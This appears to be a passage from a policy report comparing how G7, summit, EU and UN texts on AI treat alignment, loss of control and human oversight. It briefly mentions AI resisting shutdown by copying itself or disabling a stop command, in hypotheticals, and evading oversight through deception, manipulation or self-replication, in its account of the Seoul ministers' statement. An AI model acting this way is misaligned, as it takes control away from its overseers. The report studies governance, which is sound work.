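Two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 leaders welcomed a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started as that year's G7 president. The code's eleven actions build on the OECD principles.

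The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* doesn't mention alignment, loss of control or human oversight. Its list of things developers should test for does include models that copy themselves or train other models, which is one way people could lose control. This item appears between threats to health and safety and harm to society, and the code doesn't explain why self-replication would be dangerous.

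A search for "control" would mislead here too. Apart from security controls for computers and buildings, the word appears only in a passage about AI's capacity to control physical systems, where AI does the controlling. Another passage asks developers to share information about "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". "AI actors" here means people and organisations, as in the OECD principles, though the phrase could easily be misread as referring to disobedient models.

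The G7 came closer than the Bletchley governments to Asilomar principle 5, under which developers should cooperate because competitors might otherwise cut corners. The G7 said developers should join or set up mechanisms for shared safety standards and tell each other about dangerous capabilities, but it didn't give that reason.

### What ministers added in Seoul

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024, which produced separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the government texts. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The declaration discusses safety, innovation and inclusivity together, but does not address alignment,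 loss of control or human oversight.

The ministers' statement, from 27 countries and the EU, is the strongest summit text on these subjects. In it, the ministers recognised severe risks from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", such as by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating or adapting without explicit human approval. They also acknowledged the need to prevent the "misuse or misalignment" of highly autonomous models, and called for "meaningful human oversight" as one safeguard.

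The word "propensity" matters because it refers to what a model tends to do when it has the chance. Two models may be equally able to copy themselves to another computer, but one never tries and the other tries whenever someone is about to switch it off. A test of capability alone gives both the same result, although only the second has the problem that Asilomar principle 10 addresses.

China signed the Bletchley Declaration but neither government text in Seoul, so the most specific text on loss of control lacked the signature of one of the two countries where most of the leading developers are. Brazil and Ireland also signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand signed only the statement at the time.

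The ministers also wanted to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them, and to work on proposals before the next summit, in France. The UK government presented this as the first agreement among countries to develop shared risk thresholds.

### The companies' promise

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* names nine American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added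 more companies in February 2025, which MLex (2025) identified as Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai.

According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks become "intolerable" and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risks below them. The commitments don't name loss of control, alignment or human oversight, so each company chooses which severe risks to cover. These ideas appear only in the comments that accompanied the announcement. Zhipu's chief executive wanted to "align AI systems with human values", and Yi Zeng, who had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, wanted thresholds for "meaningful, effective and sufficient human control".

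Zeng also said that thresholds need to be interoperable between companies. Suppose two companies each have a model with a 1 in 500 chance of causing a severe accident. One has set its limit at 1 in 1,000 and must hold its model back, while the other has set its limit at 1 in 100 and may release. Both have kept their promise, but the more careful company loses customers. A common threshold would remove this disadvantage, so the ministers' plan could have reduced the pressure to compromise on safety, even though nobody presented it as a way to avoid a race.

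Companies have kept their promise only loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve developers published after the Seoul summit and found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had done it. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%.

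### How the EU turned the phrase into duties

The Bletchley phrase survived longest in European law. *Recital 110* of the AI Act, which explains what "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models can include, says that "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention to" misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It then lists almost the same risks as the G7 code, from chemical weapons to self-replicating models. European negotiators reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, about five weeks after Bletchley, so they had two recent international texts to draw on.

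A recital helps people interpret a law but creates no duties. The duties are in the Act's articles, which require developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The recital makes it hard for a company to argue that loss of control isn't one of the risks it must study, which might have been unclear from the articles alone.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment with human intent or values as a possible cause, so it includes the "values" that the Bletchley governments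 had left out.

A signatory first creates a safety framework, which it must also implement and keep up to date, according to the text of the commitments on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It then identifies a model's systemic risks, estimates how likely and severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and reassesses the model until all the risks are acceptable.

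Suppose a developer runs 1,000 simulated office tasks in which someone tries to stop the model halfway, and in three of them the model disables the stop command. In 2019 the developer could have ignored this result. Now it has to compare the result with criteria it wrote beforehand, and if three in 1,000 is too many, it has to retrain or restrict the model and repeat the test. The weakness is that the developer sets its own criteria, although the Commission's AI Office can question them.

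The code is voluntary, and a statement by its chairs and vice-chairs describes it as a tool for complying with the Act. A company that refuses to sign must still show in some other way that it has dealt with systemic risk, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Meta refused to sign in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The code is so explicit partly because of who drafted it. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of this chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both warnings of 2023 and led the scientific report commissioned by the Bletchley summit. The experts consulted companies and civil society widely, but unlike the AI HLEG, they didn't need 52 people to agree on a text. They also had a law that already referred to control and alignment.

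### Paris and the move to investment

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, with no "safety" in the name. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* announced "a shift from science fiction to reality" and promised a week of demonstrations and 50 projects in the public interest. The White House had also used the term "science fiction" in 2016 when it set superintelligence aside.

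India co-chaired the summit. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier describe a governance working group of 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations, which prepared for the summit over seven months. They took a broad view of governance, from technical standards to ethics guidelines. All EU member states had approved the summit's final statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the opening, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The Council circulated the text the next day as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

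The statement (copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the companies' voluntary commitments, but the only AI risks it promises to keep addressing are those to "information integrity". It omits alignment, loss of control, human oversight and the thresholds that ministers had wanted to propose by then. It does use "align" and "aligned", but to say that governance efforts should fit together and that actions should suit sustainable AI.

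This report counts loss of control as dropped because earlier texts by many of the same governments covered it. The Canadian copy lists the EU, the African Union Commission and 58 countries, including China, which had not signed in Seoul. Law Gazette reports 60 national governments.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the Americans gave no official reason, but that Vice President JD Vance told the summit too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". DW adds that he warned countries against cheap technology from authoritarian states. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, also wanted less red tape, but thought people needed some regulation to trust AI. Computing's *UK and US decline to back AI pact* reports the refusals alongside growing French and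 EU spending on AI. Macron had just announced €109 billion of investment in France.

Britain said it objected to what the statement lacked. In a letter to another member of the House of Lords, Twycross (2025), a government minister, wrote that the statement offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". A government can worry about national security threats, such as terrorists using AI, without worrying about AI that nobody can switch off, so the letter should not be read as a defence of the Bletchley agenda.

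### The renamed institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to a minister's report to the UK Parliament, Britain had launched the institute around the time of the Bletchley summit to test AI models and do safety research. The renamed institute would focus on threats such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not cover bias or freedom of speech.

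The United States followed in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that national security had been used to justify censorship and regulation. The centre's tasks include looking for back doors in foreign AI systems and making sure other countries' rules don't burden American companies.

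Britain increased public funding for value alignment after it dropped "safety" from its institute's name, although the new names suggest that both governments gave up on alignment. In July 2025 the renamed institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that started with about £15 million. Britain did remove bias, a concern of AI ethics researchers, from the institute's work.

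### New Delhi and 90 countries

*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that India's summit in February 2026 was the first in the series held in the Global South, and that it ended with investment pledges of about $200 billion. *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (The Week, 2026) says India wanted to widen a debate that had concentrated on frontier risks to include economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability. Many governments had good reason to want this, because for a country with few data centres and little AI in its own languages, being left out is a more immediate danger than a model that resists shutdown.

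The New Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has seven themes, including access to AI resources, science, skills and energy efficiency. It doesn't contain the words "safety" or "risk". At Bletchley, governments had written that deepening their understanding of potential risks was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that deepening their understanding "of the potential security aspects remains important". The sentences are so similar that the drafters may have adapted the earlier one, using a milder noun and adjective.

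The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft sent to member states' delegations nine days before the declaration's date. It differs from the final text only in small corrections, so if an earlier version covered loss of control, the drafters had removed the passage by then.

Countries continued to sign the declaration after the summit. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 countries, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development. The ministry's later list adds Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, bringing the total to 90 countries. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed the declaration.

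The companies' promises changed as well. In Seoul they had promised to hold back models that were too dangerous. In New Delhi, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), they made a new set of Frontier AI Impact Commitments, starting with one on data about how people use AI. Such data may help economists and policymakers, but the commitment doesn't require any company to hold back a product.

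| Text | Who agreed | Alignment | Loss of control | Human oversight | Nearest passage on a developer race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | G7 | None | Tests for "self-replicating" models | None | Shared safety standards |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Alignment with human intent" | "Issues of control" | "Appropriate human oversight" | Accelerating investment, as background |
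| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | None | None | None |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Preventing "misalignment" | Models that "evade human oversight" | "Meaningful human oversight" | Plans for shared risk thresholds |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | None | None | None | A promise to hold back a model if its risks are intolerable |
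| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 governments, without the US and UK | None | None | None | Avoiding "market concentration" |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD | None | None | None | None |

### Did larger groups write weaker texts?

The number of signatories seems to explain a lot, since the two largest groups agreed on the two texts with the least about control. But the ten countries that signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul were the smallest group at any summit, and their declaration doesn't mention loss of control either. The next day, a group almost three times as large agreed on the most specific passage of all. Technology ministers may have been more willing than presidents and prime ministers to discuss deception and replication.

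The hosts' aims fit the pattern better. Britain wanted a summit about the dangers of frontier AI and invited a limited group of countries to discuss them. France wanted investment and AI in the public interest, and India wanted development and broad participation. Neither France nor India had rejected the idea of loss of control, since both had signed the Bletchley Declaration and the ministers' statement in Seoul. Of the 27 countries behind that statement, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. A host that chooses the themes and writes the first draft can evidently drop a subject even when the other governments haven't changed their minds about it.

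The change of government in Washington also mattered. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden, refused in Paris under President Trump, and signed again in New Delhi. The Paris statement had endorsed a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and mentioned gender equality and the Sustainable Development Goals. The New Delhi declaration has none of these and stresses national sovereignty and "industry-led voluntary measures". India may have wanted a text that Washington could sign. Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi is harder to explain by its stated reasons for refusing in Paris, because the new declaration is no clearer about global governance and contains little about national security.

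### The United Nations and the next summit

United Nations agreements call for human oversight of AI but leave the question of loss of control to scientists. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a US-proposed resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. It encourages human oversight, such as the review of automated decisions. The Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted that September, also calls for human oversight and promises a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance.

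The UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel on AI and the dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. The panel has 40 members and covers only non-military AI. Its reports must be relevant to policy but can't prescribe it, so the panel can tell governments how likely loss of control is but can't recommend that they slow AI development. In February 2026, days before the New Delhi summit, the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The 2025 resolution scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

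Switzerland plans to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. It agreed to the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi and to the ministers' statement in Seoul, so its signatures don't indicate which of these texts it will follow on loss of control.

### Why the race stayed out

Race avoidance did not return to the summit texts when alignment did. The best explanation is still that governments don't trust one another to hold back, but the Bletchley Declaration shows that distrust can't be the whole reason. The United States and China both signed it, and neither would have given anything up by agreeing that competition can lead developers to neglect safety. Such a sentence would have described a danger, as the one on "issues of control" does. But unlike that sentence, which is about a model's behaviour, it would have raised the question of what governments themselves were doing to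 speed up the race.

Advisers have been more willing than governments to warn about the effects of competition. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, discusses how competition can lead companies and governments to invest less in managing risks. The United Nations' advisory body on AI warned in 2024 of regulatory "races to the bottom", in which countries weaken their rules to attract business. Governments had commissioned the first report, and the UN Secretary-General had convened the advisory body, but neither warning appears in the Paris or New Delhi texts.

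Other government texts do mention a race, but with a different meaning. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons. The resolution expresses concern about an arms race, which is the kind of race Asilomar principle 18 addresses. The American government used the word about AI development itself in July 2025, when it titled its national AI action plan *Winning the Race*.
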